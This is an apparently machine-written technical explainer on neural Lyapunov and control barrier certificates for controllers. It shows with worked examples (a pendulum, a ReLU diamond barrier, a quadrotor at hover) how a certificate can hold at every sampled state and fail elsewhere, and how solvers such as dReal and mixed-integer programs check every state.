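# Neural Lyapunov and barrier certificates that fail outside the sampled states

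## What do Lyapunov and barrier certificates prove, and how are neural ones trained?

To prove that a controlled machine is stable or safe, an engineer can use a certificate, which is a function of the machine's state that satisfies a few inequalities at every state in some region. Since about 2018, many researchers have trained neural networks as certificates. Training checks the inequalities only at a finite sample of states, but the proof requires them to hold at all of the infinitely many states in the region.

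The systems in question change over time according to

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. The function f gives the motion without any control, u is the control that a motor or thruster supplies, and g gives the effect of that control. An inverted pendulum is the usual small example. Its state is the angle θ from upright together with the angular velocity ω, and its control is a torque at the pivot. For a 1 kg mass on a frictionless, weightless 1 m rod,

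dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = 9.81 sin θ + u.

Without torque, even the slightest lean grows until the pendulum falls. A controller is a rule that picks u from x, and a certificate can show that the rule works.

### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

The Lyapunov function V, which dates from the late 1800s, behaves like a generalised energy. It is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory. With the target at x = 0, the conditions are V(0) = 0 and, at every other state of the region,

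V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u(x)) < 0.

The product in the last condition is the Lie derivative of V, the rate at which V changes as the system moves. It can be computed at any state from the gradient of V and the equations of motion, without solving the differential equation. Lecture notes from Caltech describe the method as turning a question about trajectories over time into a check of inequalities, but add that it gives no procedure for finding V.

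If the inequalities hold throughout a region D around the target, trajectories that start close enough to the target converge to it. The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges, and it is tempting to assume that D lies inside it. A set of lecture slides, *Exponential Stability & Region of Attraction*, warns against this and gives an example:

dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂.

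This is a damped spring whose pull weakens as it stretches and vanishes at x₁ = √3, about 1.73. The function V = (3/2)x₁² − (1/6)x₁⁴ + x₁x₂ + x₂² meets every Lyapunov condition in the strip −√3 < x₁ < √3. A trajectory that starts at x₁ = 1.7 with velocity 1 still crosses 1.73 almost at once and never returns, because the spring force beyond that point pushes outward. V decreases the whole time the state is in the strip, but the trajectory leaves through a part of the edge where V is slightly lower than at the start.

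The argument holds if it is restricted to a sublevel set of V. V is at least 2.25 on the edges of the strip and can only fall along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts inside the strip with V < 2.25 cannot reach an edge. The set of such states is therefore forward invariant, meaning that trajectories that start in it never leave. Because V keeps falling, they also converge to the target. The same reasoning applies to any bounded sublevel set {V ≤ c} that lies wholly inside the checked region, and a Lyapunov certificate proves that this set is a region of attraction. States elsewhere in the checked region "have no guarantees on stability or convergence", as *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) notes. The literature sometimes omits this restriction. The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022)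 states the stability theorem with the whole domain as the region of attraction, which is correct only if no trajectory can leave the domain.

### Barrier functions and invariance

Safety asks for less than convergence. The state may wander as long as it never enters an unsafe set. A control barrier function h proves this if the set where h(x) ≥ 0 contains no unsafe state and if

sup over u of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x)).

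L_f h is short for ∇h·f and L_g h for ∇h·g, so the bracket is the rate of change of h under the control u. The supremum is over the controls the machine can apply. α is strictly increasing with α(0) = 0, and a common choice is α(h) = ah with a > 0. Ames, Coogan and colleagues give this definition in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), and current work such as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) still uses it.

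Suppose a controller always picks a u that satisfies the inequality. If α is linear, then dh/dt ≥ −ah, which integrates to h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at). If h starts positive, it may shrink towards zero but cannot cross it. On the boundary, h = 0, so dh/dt ≥ 0 and h cannot decrease. The set h ≥ 0 is therefore forward invariant. For a general α, the proof uses a theorem of Nagumo from the 1940s that concerns only the boundary, and it requires the gradient of h to be nonzero there. Where the gradient is zero, dh/dt is also zero, so the inequality holds on the boundary whichever way the system moves.

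Earlier barrier conditions required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, so the system could never move closer to the boundary. The term −α(h) permits such movement and restricts it only as h gets small. Ames and colleagues show that this weaker condition is also close to necessary. If some controller keeps a bounded set h ≥ 0 invariant, and the gradient condition holds, then h satisfies the inequality on that set.

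Finding a valid h takes some care even for the pendulum. Say the angle must stay within 0.5 radians of upright. The obvious candidate, h = 0.25 − θ², fails because torque changes the velocity and has no immediate effect on the angle, so L_g h is zero everywhere. At θ = 0.5 with the pendulum moving outward, no torque can stop h from going negative in the next instant. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) treats this as the problem of higher relative degree, and leaves open how to build a barrier for such cases when the control has limits. With an unlimited motor, the pendulum's barrier can include the velocity, as in h = 0.25 − θ² − ω². A torque that makes dω/dt = −θ then keeps h constant, so the inequality holds at every state with h ≥ 0.

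### How a controller uses h while it runs

A barrier function can also supervise a controller that nobody has proved safe. At each moment the ordinary controller proposes a control u_nom, and a small optimisation problem finds the nearest control that satisfies the barrier inequality:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. Walking robots have run similar programs, built on Lyapunov functions, at 200 to 1,000 cycles a second.

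For the pendulum at θ = 0.4 and ω = 0.2, with α(h) = h, we get h = 0.05, L_f h of about −1.69 and L_g h = −0.4, so the constraint becomes u ≤ −4.1 newton metres. If the ordinary controller proposes zero torque, the program changes it to −4.1, but it leaves a proposal of −5 unchanged. If the motor can deliver only 3 newton metres, the program has no solution. This is a known problem in practice, and Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive conditions that rule it out for linear systems in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*.

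All of this assumes that h is correct. The program's only information about danger is the value and gradient of h at the current state. If a trained copy of h had the correct value at this state but a slope along ω of +0.4 instead of −0.4, the constraint would become u ≥ −3.5. The filter would then change a safe proposal of −5 to −3.5, which is too weak. An error in a barrier function can therefore invalidate the proof and also make the filter replace a good control with a bad one at the states where the error lies.

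Lyapunov functions fit the same scheme, with the constraint that V must decrease. When a controller must be both stable and safe, designers usually add a slack variable r ≥ 0 to the stability constraint but not to the safety constraint, so the controller can pause its progress toward the target to stay safe.

### Why neural networks

For a linear system, solving one matrix equation gives a quadratic Lyapunov function. For nonlinear systems, engineers long designed V and h by hand, which took intuition and some luck. Sum-of-squares programming automated part of this work by restricting V to polynomials and requiring both V and its rate of decrease to be sums of squares of other polynomials. A sum of squares is never negative, so a solution is valid at every state, apart from numerical error.

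The method has severe restrictions, though. It requires polynomial dynamics, and even a pendulum's dynamics include a sine. The computation grows quickly with the degree of the polynomials, and the problem stops being convex (one in which any local optimum is a global one) when the search covers the controller as well as the certificate. Dawson and colleagues report that the method failed for numerical reasons on a car model with seven state variables, even after they approximated the dynamics with polynomials. Some quite simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

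A quadratic V also restricts the shape of the certified region, because its level sets are ellipsoids. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, point out that an ellipsoid inside an irregular region of attraction leaves much of it uncertified. They trained a network whose level sets could bend to fit the region, and tested it on a simulated pendulum. A network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region with a manageable number of parameters. A first layer of d units on n state variables has on the order of nd weights, while a polynomial of degree d has roughly n^d terms. Most learned certificates are networks, although *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses language models to propose certificates and automated provers to check them. Training a network does not produce a proof along with the certificate, which was the best property of the sum-of-squares method.

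### Training on samples

To set up the search, Dawson and colleagues rewrite every certificate condition as a violation c(x) that must satisfy c(x) ≤ 0 for all x. Some of these translations are direct:

- V decreases: c(x) = L_f V(x) + L_g V(x)u + κV(x), with a small κ > 0 so that the decrease is strict.
- An unsafe state lies outside the set h ≥ 0: c(x) = h(x) + ε at every unsafe x, with a small ε > 0.
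- Some control keeps the system in the set: c(x) = −α(h(x)) − sup over u of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u].

Gradient descent cannot handle a constraint at infinitely many points. So the "for all x" becomes a sample of N states, and the constraint becomes a penalty, the empirical loss:

loss = (1/N) Σⱼ max(c(xⱼ), 0).

Each state adds to the loss the amount by which it violates the condition, or zero if it satisfies the condition, even narrowly. With several conditions, training minimises a weighted sum of such averages. No human has to label the data, since the equations of motion and the current network determine c at any state. In continuous time, the network needs smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the Lie derivative uses the network's gradient. Training produces a candidate, a function that nobody has yet shown to satisfy the inequalities everywhere. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020),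 in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, minimise nearly the same loss but then use a solver to search all states for violations.

In their survey, Dawson and colleagues trained a neural network V for the pendulum, with two hidden layers of 64 units, on 10,000 states drawn uniformly from a box of angles and velocities. The loss penalised a nonzero V at the target and any increase of V. Its most heavily weighted term was the average slack r, the amount by which a quadratic program had to relax the condition dV/dt ≤ −V to find a control. In the trajectories they plot, the controller steadily decreases V and stabilises the pendulum.

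The other run trained a barrier function for a satellite that must stay between 0.25 and 1.5 distance units from a target craft. Its state has six variables, three for position and three for velocity. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units and trained on 100,000 states. The loss penalised the wrong sign of h on safe and unsafe samples, plus the slack in the safety filter. (The survey takes h ≤ 0 as the safe set, so its h is the negative of the one used above.) The survey's evidence is a two-dimensional slice through the learned function and a sample trajectory that stays within both distance limits.

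The pendulum's 10,000 points would fill a 100 by 100 grid in its two-dimensional state space. The satellite has 100,000 points, but in six dimensions that is fewer than seven per axis, so its sample is far sparser and an inequality has more room to fail between the points. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore say that neural certificates serve as proofs of safety "once verified". Dawson and colleagues likewise warn that even when their loss reaches zero, it provides "only statistical evidence of validity".

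## How can a certificate hold at every sampled state and still be false?

Take the one-dimensional system

dx/dt = −x + 1.5·exp(−((x − 0.9)/0.05)²)

with the candidate V = x². The first term pulls the state towards 0. The second term is a narrow bump that pushes the state away from 0, and it matters only close to x = 0.9. (At x = 0 it is about 10⁻¹⁴¹, small enough to ignore.)

Suppose we sample x every 0.2 from −1.6 to 1.6. The samples nearest the bump are 0.8 and 1.0, where dV/dt is −1.24 and −1.95, close to the −1.28 and −2 it would be without the bump. V decreases at every nonzero sample by a comfortable margin, so the empirical loss is zero. But at x = 0.9, dV/dt is +1.08, and V increases everywhere between about 0.863 and 0.934. A trajectory that starts at 1.5 never reaches 0, because it slows down and stops near 0.934, where the bump cancels the pull toward 0.

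This violation is 0.07 wide, so a grid with a spacing of 0.05 will always have a point inside it. But the designer would need to know the width in advance to choose that spacing, and grids take too much computation as the number of state variables grows.

### How much can samples miss?

Suppose a candidate certificate for a six-variable system fails inside a box that is 14.7% as wide as the domain along each axis. The box fills only 0.147⁶ of the domain, or about 0.001%. A fresh state drawn uniformly from the domain therefore misses the box with probability 0.99999. The chance that 100,000 such states all miss it, the same number used to train the satellite barrier in the previous section, is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37%. With twelve variables, a box of the same proportions fills one ten-billionth of the domain, and 100,000 samples will almost certainly miss it.

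If all 100,000 fresh samples satisfy the inequality, we can be 95% confident that violations fill less than 0.003% of the domain. But in six dimensions, a box 17.6% as wide as the domain on each axis takes up only about 0.003% of the volume.

A certificate that satisfies the inequality at its training samples is less likely to be valid than one that satisfies it at the same number of fresh samples. The optimiser adjusted the network until the inequality held at the training states, so it holds there partly because of the fitting. A large enough network could satisfy the inequality at all of them and violate it in most of the space between them.

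Violations also tend to occur where the inequality holds by only a small margin, such as near the equilibrium, where V and its rate of change both go to zero and a tiny error in the network can flip a sign. In *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) trained a small network for an oscillator with random noise, and it failed its condition in a region around the equilibrium. They covered that region with a separate quadratic function and used the network only farther out.

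### Violations with zero volume

More random samples do not help if the violating set has zero volume. This can happen in networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Such a network is made of flat pieces, and its gradient jumps at the kinks where they meet. If the violations lie only on these kinks, a randomly drawn state has probability zero of hitting one.

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example with two state variables:

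dx₁/dt = x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂.

The state must stay within distance 3 of the origin. The candidate barrier is b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, which four ReLU units can represent. The set b ≥ 0 is a diamond with corners at distance 1 from the origin, so it contains no unsafe state. Wherever the gradient of b exists, its x₁ component is +1 or −1, so the control affects b. Since u has no limit, some value of u satisfies the barrier inequality at each of these states.

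The problem is at the top corner of the diamond, (0, 1). The inequality requires u to be at most about −5 on the edge just to the right of the corner and at least about +5 on the edge just to the left. No single value of u satisfies both, and u doesn't directly affect x₂, which is rising at a rate of 5, so the state leaves through the corner.

The barrier is also wrong well beyond that corner. Inside the diamond, |x₁| is at most 1, so whenever x₂ > 0.2, x₂ keeps rising whatever the controller does, and the trajectory eventually leaves the diamond. These states and their mirror images at the bottom make up 64% of the diamond's area. A barrier that passes at every randomly drawn state can therefore be wrong about most of the set it describes.

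Most kinks are harmless. For example, in a barrier that Zhang and colleagues trained for the same system, four flat pieces meet at one boundary point, and u affects the barrier with the same sign on all four, so a sufficiently large negative u satisfies the barrier condition on every piece. Smooth activation functions such as tanh remove kinks but do not guarantee a correct barrier. A tanh barrier that Zhang and colleagues trained for the satellite problem also had a safety violation.

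### A quadrotor barrier that failed at hover

A smooth network can still have a kink if its inputs have one. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, encountered this problem with a twelve-state quadrotor. They wanted one barrier that works for any obstacle on any map, so they trained a tanh network on the vehicle's state relative to a single obstacle. The controller evaluates the network once per obstacle.

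Their first version described the relative state with nine numbers, including the total rotation rate ‖ω‖. They drew random states from a narrow band around the boundary of the safe set, −0.02 < h < 0.05, and the barrier inequality held at 99.97% of them. When they set the angular velocity to zero, as it is at hover, the inequality held at only 69.61%.

The cause is that ‖ω‖ has a kink at ω = 0, just as |x| does at x = 0. The barrier depends on a torque being able to slow the vehicle's rotation at once, which is impossible when the vehicle is not rotating. Random states essentially never have an angular velocity of exactly zero, so the overall figure was almost perfect, but many of the test flights started at rest.

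Bhave and Khound replaced the nine numbers with sixteen measured in the vehicle's own frame, including the three components of ω separately. This removed the kink, and the share at hover rose to 99.06%. The overall share barely changed, from 99.97% to 99.98%, so a designer looking only at that number would have had little reason to prefer the better barrier.

They found a similar weakness in a simpler aircraft that moves in a vertical plane. When this aircraft is below an obstacle, it can slow its climb only by cutting thrust and letting gravity act. When it is above one, it can brake much harder. The aircraft hit an obstacle in 3 of 288 runs from rest when the barrier's inputs omitted the direction of the obstacle, and in none when they included it. That difference could be chance, so they tested fast approaches from below. Of the 65 starts where braking could have prevented a collision,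 the aircraft collided in 16 without the direction input and in 5 with it. Getting this clearer result required first working out which states to test.

For the planar aircraft and for a point mass with controllable acceleration, the study also checked boxes of states using bound propagation, which gives guaranteed bounds over a whole box. The inequality provably held throughout 99.62% of the boxes for the point mass and 97.20% for the aircraft. The boxes were tiny and randomly placed, so these percentages estimate how much of the region such a method could certify but do not certify the region itself. For the point mass, the inequality also failed at 0.044% of individually sampled states, so even smaller boxes could not have certified the whole region. For the quadrotor, the study checked only individual states.

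### Controls that stay fixed between updates

Even a barrier whose inequality holds at every state can fail on a real machine. The proof assumes the controller adjusts u continuously, but a digital controller picks a value and holds it until the next update.

The pendulum from the previous section has the barrier h = 0.25 − θ² − ω², which is valid everywhere if the motor is strong enough. At θ = 0.4 and ω = 0.3, the state is on the boundary, h = 0. If the ordinary controller proposes zero torque, the safety filter changes it to −4.22 newton metres, which makes dh/dt exactly zero. If that torque is then held for 0.05 seconds, the pendulum leans further, the torque from gravity increases, and the motor torque is no longer enough. At the end of the step h is about −0.002, so the state has left the safe set even though the barrier inequality held at the moment of the update.

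Bhave and Khound's controllers also held each control for 0.05 seconds. To compensate, they simulated each proposed control for one step before applying it and rejected it if h became negative for any obstacle. A stronger "backup" version also simulated 26 steps of braking afterwards. After rejecting a control, the controller tried more cautious ones and braked as a last resort.

Each row of the table gives the results of 288 runs that started from rest. The controller was supposed to keep a margin of 0.4 metres around each obstacle. No run hit an obstacle itself.

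| Vehicle and check | Runs where h went negative | Runs that entered the margin | Closest approach (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, one-step | 16 | 1 | 0.388 |
| Planar aircraft, one-step | 10 | 1 | 0.236 |
| Quadrotor, one-step | 4 | 4 | 0.240 |
| Quadrotor, backup | 1 | 1 | 0.378 |
| Quadrotor on new maps, one-step | 11 | 7 | 0.150 |
| Quadrotor on new maps, backup | 11 | 6 | 0.253 |

In every quadrotor run, the barrier inequality held at each state the vehicle visited in the boundary band. The barrier function h still went negative, because it can fall faster during a step than the inequality at the start of the step allows. Without the check, 5 of 576 quadrotor runs ended in a collision, while no point-mass or planar-aircraft runs did.

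A stricter inequality, with enough margin to cover the worst change during one step, would close this gap. Bhave and Khound leave that to future work. Without that margin, a continuous-time proof about their barrier would not cover the controller used in flight.

### What can statistics guarantee?

Samples can support a claim about probability. Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, work with whole trajectories instead of single states. They draw n random starting states, record the trajectories, and look for a function that satisfies the certificate inequality along all of them with a margin γ, so c(x) ≤ −γ instead of c(x) ≤ 0. They then bound the probability that a new trajectory from the same distribution violates c(x) ≤ 0 anywhere. With high confidence, and apart from a smaller term, it is at most

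C · k · (log n)³ / (γ² n),

where k is the number of parameters and C depends on how fast the functions involved can change. The factor k accounts for the network's freedom to fit its own samples, so the bound needs no separate test set. *Adversarially Robust Stability Certificates can be Sample-Efficient* (2021) uses the same k/n rate, again with a margin.

The bound is often too loose to use. The pendulum network in the previous section, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has 4,417 parameters. With 10,000 trajectories, k/n is 0.44 and (log n)³ is about 780. Unless C/γ² is very small, the bound exceeds 1 and gives no information.

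Testing on fresh trajectories gives better numbers. Boffi and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot recovering from random pushes, and trained a Lyapunov function V on 50,000 recoveries. They tested it on 10,000 more and computed an upper bound on the violation rate at 99% confidence. The median bound over 30 repetitions was 1.11%, so V might fail to decrease as required at some point in about one recovery out of 90. That may be acceptable for some purposes, but the bound applies only to the kind of pushes they simulated, not to harder pushes or to a controller that takes the robot into different states.

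Under stronger assumptions, Boffi and colleagues turn the probability into a statement about every state. If the set of states that violate the inequality has a small volume, it cannot contain a large ball, so every violating state is near one that satisfies the inequality. If neighbouring trajectories also stay close, the inequality must nearly hold at the violating state too. The result covers every state in a slightly smaller region except a ball around the target, and the guaranteed decrease is somewhat slower.

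The assumption about neighbouring trajectories is stronger than the stability that a Lyapunov function is meant to prove. Shrinking the excluded ball to a radius ζ in p dimensions also takes on the order of k·ζ^(−2p) trajectories. For ζ = 0.1, that is 10,000 trajectories per parameter in two dimensions and a trillion per parameter in six. Boffi and colleagues note that this exponential growth with dimension is unavoidable without more structure.

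### When are small violations harmless?

One might hope that a trajectory simply passes through a small region where V increases and loses more on the way than it gained. Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2018), in *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems*, prove that this happens under certain conditions. They consider a shell around the target, c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, in which V decreases faster than aV except in some bad regions. The theorem requires that

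- the system never stands still in the shell, so f(x) ≠ 0 throughout;
- V never rises faster than a·c₁;
- each connected bad region has a volume below some threshold.

The proof uses a thin tube around the trajectory. Where V is rising, the whole tube must lie inside a bad region, because dV/dt cannot change abruptly. The tube's volume is its cross-section times its length, so a small bad region can hold only a short tube. The system moves at some minimum speed, so it soon leaves the region. V may rise briefly, but its net change over the whole passage is negative.

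The system at the start of this section violates the first condition because it stands still at 0.863 and 0.934. Narrowing the bump would not help, because in one dimension the state stands still at both ends of any interval where V = x² increases, so it can never cross that interval towards the target. In higher dimensions, a trajectory can keep moving through a region where V increases, and the theorem becomes useful.

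The theorem guarantees less than a true Lyapunov function does. A trajectory that starts slightly inside the outer edge never leaves and ends up in a set slightly larger than V ≤ c₁, but it need not converge to the target. V must also have a continuous gradient, so the theorem does not apply to a ReLU network with kinks.

Sampling can bound the total volume of the bad regions, and therefore the volume of each one, but it is harder to tell whether that volume is small enough. Liu and colleagues derive a threshold proportional to the volume of a ball with one dimension fewer than the state space. For a system with six variables and a ball of radius 0.1, the ball's volume is about 0.00005. Computing the threshold also requires Lipschitz constants and the system's minimum speed in the shell, which samples alone do not provide. Dawson and colleagues group this theory with statistical bounds as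 "relatively soft guarantees".

### Watching the certificate at run time

A runtime monitor checks the certificate only along the path the machine takes, so it doesn't have to cover a high-dimensional region. If the monitor detects a violation, it triggers a fail-safe, such as braking.

The monitor has to act early enough, though. In the diamond example, a monitor that waits until no control satisfies the inequality would raise the alarm at the corner, where x₂ is 1, but no control can keep the state inside once x₂ has passed 0.2. A useful monitor therefore has to look ahead, as Bhave and Khound's backup check does by simulating 1.3 seconds of braking before it accepts a control. The check depends on an accurate model for that period, and Bhave and Khound did not certify the check or the braking manoeuvre.

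Their experiments also suggest that a monitor cannot replace a good barrier. When they removed the barrier constraint and kept only a check on the distance to obstacles, the quadrotor collided in 23 of 288 runs with the one-step check and in 10 with the backup check. With both the learned barrier and a check, it had no collisions on the same maps. A hand-designed barrier with the backup check also had no collisions on those maps, although it classed fewer fast approaches as safe.

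Finally, the fail-safe must still be able to save the machine when the monitor triggers it. Bhave and Khound started the quadrotor 288 times close to an obstacle and moving towards it. With the barrier and the backup check, it survived all 103 cases in which braking alone could have saved it, but crashed in 183 of the other 185.

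## How can a solver check every state and return counterexamples?

A solver works on the formulas for the dynamics, the controller and the certificate instead of sampling states. It either proves that no state in the region violates an inequality or returns a state that may violate it. Training can use that state as a new sample, and training and solving alternate until the solver finds no counterexample. This is the learner-verifier loop, also called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS).

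### One loop, step by step

Chang and colleagues built such a loop to train a controller together with a tanh network V:

1. Start the controller from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design based on a linear approximation of the dynamics near the target. Gradient descent rarely finds a good controller from random values. V can start with random weights.
2. Train both on 500 or 1,000 sampled states with a loss that penalises violations.
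3. Ask the SMT solver dReal for a state x in the region with ‖x‖² ≥ ε and either V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u(x)) ≥ 0.
4. If dReal returns a state, add it to the training set and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The formula in step 3 is the negation of the Lyapunov conditions, except that it leaves out a small ball around the target.

To solve such a formula, dReal divides the region into boxes and computes bounds on each expression over each box. It discards a box if the bounds rule out a violation and splits it if they don't. In the system from the previous section, dx/dt = −x + 1.5·exp(−((x − 0.9)/0.05)²) with V = x², a grid of samples missed the bump at 0.9. On the box from 0.5 to 0.6, the bump is practically zero, so dV/dt is at most about −0.5 and dReal discards the box. On the box from 0.8 to 1.0, −x lies between −1 and −0.8 and the bump between 0.03 and 1.5, so the bounds on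 dx/dt are −0.97 and 0.7, and dReal has to split the box. On the smaller box from 0.89 to 0.91, dx/dt is at least 0.53, so V increases at every state in it, and finding this violation didn't require knowing the width of the bump in advance.

dReal cannot keep splitting forever, so it uses a tolerance δ. If it returns "unsatisfiable", that proves the formula has no solution. Its other answer means only that a slightly loosened formula has a solution. This pair of guarantees is called delta-completeness. The *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) gives a simple example of loosening, where x = 0 becomes |x| < δ. With δ = 0.01, the value Chang and colleagues used, dReal might return a state where dV/dt is −0.005, even though the Lyapunov condition holds there.

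A spurious counterexample like this does no harm as training data, because the learner computes the loss from the real inequality, and the loss at that state is zero. But it can waste time, because the loop continues as long as dReal returns such states, and the loop isn't guaranteed to end.

It did stop on four control problems. Chang and colleagues give no unit for the times, which are presumably seconds.

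| System | State variables | Learning time | Checking time | Iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 25.5 | 0.6 | 430 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 36.3 | 0.2 | 610 |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | 1,455 | 51 | 3,000 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 6,000 | 458 | 4,000 |

Checking took less than a tenth of the total time in every case. Checking the robot took nine times as long as checking the aircraft, which has two more state variables, so the number of variables alone does not determine the checking time. Chang and colleagues also ran dReal on Lyapunov functions from sum-of-squares programming, and only the one for the pendulum passed.

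The ball excluded from these proofs has radius √ε, which for the pendulum was 0.5 during training and 0.2 in the final check. Even the smaller radius allows a lean of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, though Chang and colleagues describe disturbances inside the ball as physically insignificant. The proofs show that trajectories starting in a suitable sublevel set of V reach the smallest sublevel set containing the ball and stay there, but not that the pendulum converges to upright. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) make the same criticism in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*.

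The other qualification is that, for the ducted fan and the link robot, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly after training had converged, because dReal otherwise ran into numerical problems. They leave the details to a project website. The relaxation matters because a check that excluded only states with dV/dt ≥ 0.001, for example, would allow V to rise slowly.

### Why the target needs separate treatment

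Other solvers can have the same trouble near the target as dReal. V has its minimum there, so its gradient shrinks to zero, and so does the system's speed. Their product, dV/dt, shrinks faster than either. For dx/dt = −x and V = x², dV/dt = −2x², which is −2 at x = 1 but only −0.0002 at x = 0.01. With δ = 0.01, dReal could return any state with |x| < 0.07 as a counterexample.

A trained network will usually have real violations there as well. Suppose it learned V = x² + 0.01x instead of x². Then dV/dt = −2x² − 0.01x, which is positive for x between −0.005 and 0. More training can make this interval shorter, but it disappears only if the slope at the target is exactly zero.

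One solution is to build the correct behaviour into the network. Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, uses

V(x) = V₀(x)·exp(N(x) − N(0)),

where N is a tanh network and V₀ is a simpler function already proved to be a Lyapunov function near the target. V is positive away from the target whatever the weights of N are. Close to the target the exponential is nearly 1, so V behaves like V₀. For dx/dt = −x and V₀ = x²,

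dV/dt = exp(N(x) − N(0))·(−2x² − x³N′(x)).

If the slope N′ never exceeds 10 in absolute value, this is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 0.2. A short calculation thus covers the inner ball, including states arbitrarily close to the target, so dReal only has to check the states outside it. dReal also checks that the chosen sublevel set doesn't touch the edge of the region.

Liu certified regions of attraction for a model of two electrical generators and for a system whose linear approximation at the target is zero, which rules out the usual quadratic V₀. Both systems have two state variables, and N had two hidden layers of 32 units. Liu also trained a candidate certificate for a system with ten variables and tested it on about a million random states. Roughly half fell inside the proposed region, and V decreased at every one of those. Liu calls this numerical evidence rather than a certificate,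 and notes that such high-dimensional systems remain difficult for dReal and other current verifiers.

Bechihi and Kapnopoulos also treat the region near the target separately. Their V is the square of a network's output plus a quadratic term, and they choose the quadratic term's coefficients so that V provably decreases near the target. They use dReal to check the states farther out.

### Turning the check into an optimisation problem

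If every part of the system is piecewise linear, a solver can find the largest violation exactly. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) does this for discrete-time systems. It uses leaky ReLU networks, which have a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs, for the controller, the dynamics and most of V. The violation V(next state) − V(x) + κV(x), with a small κ > 0 as before, is then a piecewise-linear function of the current state x. It doesn't involve the gradient of V, so kinks in V cause no difficulty.

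The solver needs a way to express each unit with linear constraints. For an ordinary ReLU unit y = max(0, z), suppose its input z always lies between l < 0 and u > 0. (Here u is a bound, not the control.) A binary variable β, which can be only 0 or 1, then describes the unit exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uβ, y ≤ z − l(1 − β).

The constraints force y = z when β = 1 and y = 0 when β = 0. The bounds l and u can come from interval arithmetic or from smaller optimisation problems. A unit whose input cannot change sign over the region needs no binary variable.

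With these constraints in place, the check is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) that maximises the violation over the region. If the maximum is zero or less, the inequality holds everywhere. If it is positive, the solver returns the state with the worst violation. Take

next x = 0.5x + 3·max(0, x − 0.8)

on the interval from −1 to 1, with V = |x| and κ = 0.05. For β = 0 the state is at most 0.8, the unit is off and the violation is −0.45|x|, which is never positive. For β = 1 the state is at least 0.8 and the violation is 2.55x − 2.4, which reaches 0.15 at x = 1. So x = 1 is a counterexample, and indeed the system moves from 1 to 1.1. If the factor 3 were 2, the violation for β = 1 would be 1.55x − 1.6, which is at most −0.05. The overall maximum would then be 0, at the target, and the candidate would be proved.

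This kind of MILP check includes the target x* itself, so it doesn't need to exclude a ball around it. Dai and colleagues added a term |R(x − x*)|₁ to V, where R is a trained matrix, so that V can grow in proportion to the distance from the target. Without this term, V would most likely be a sloping plane around the target and so negative on one side. In practice, MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so a maximum of zero means zero within a small tolerance.

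While searching for the worst counterexample, the solver also finds others, which Dai and colleagues added to the training set. As an alternative, they used gradient descent to reduce the maximum violation directly. Their controllers stabilised a pendulum and 2D and 3D quadrotors, and outperformed an LQR controller.

A problem with k binary variables has up to 2^k combinations of their values. Solvers rule out many of these in groups, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of units.

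### Exact conditions for ReLU barriers

As the diamond example showed, a ReLU barrier in continuous time can fail at its kinks, where it has no gradient. Some checkers assign the network a gradient there. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) object that this makes the proof invalid, because the usual theorem requires a continuous gradient.

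Zhang and colleagues had derived conditions in 2023 that treat the kinks correctly. Like Nagumo's theorem, these conditions concern only the boundary h = 0. On a flat piece of the network, h has a constant gradient w, and at each boundary state inside the piece some allowed control u must satisfy

w·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ 0.

At a kink, some control must both keep the state moving within one of the adjoining pieces and keep h from falling on that piece. The conditions allow any control the machine can apply. Checkers that fix one controller in advance may reject a valid barrier only because that controller was a poor choice.

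The algorithm has to list all pieces along the boundary and the places where they meet, and there can be thousands. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reduces this work by adding a training penalty when nearby states on the boundary switch on different units, which encourages larger flat pieces. For a network with four layers of eight units on the satellite problem, a strong penalty cut the number of boundary pieces from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the safe set. The verifier starts from one boundary piece and moves to its neighbours. It runs quick sufficient tests before checking the full conditions, and adds any counterexample to the training set.

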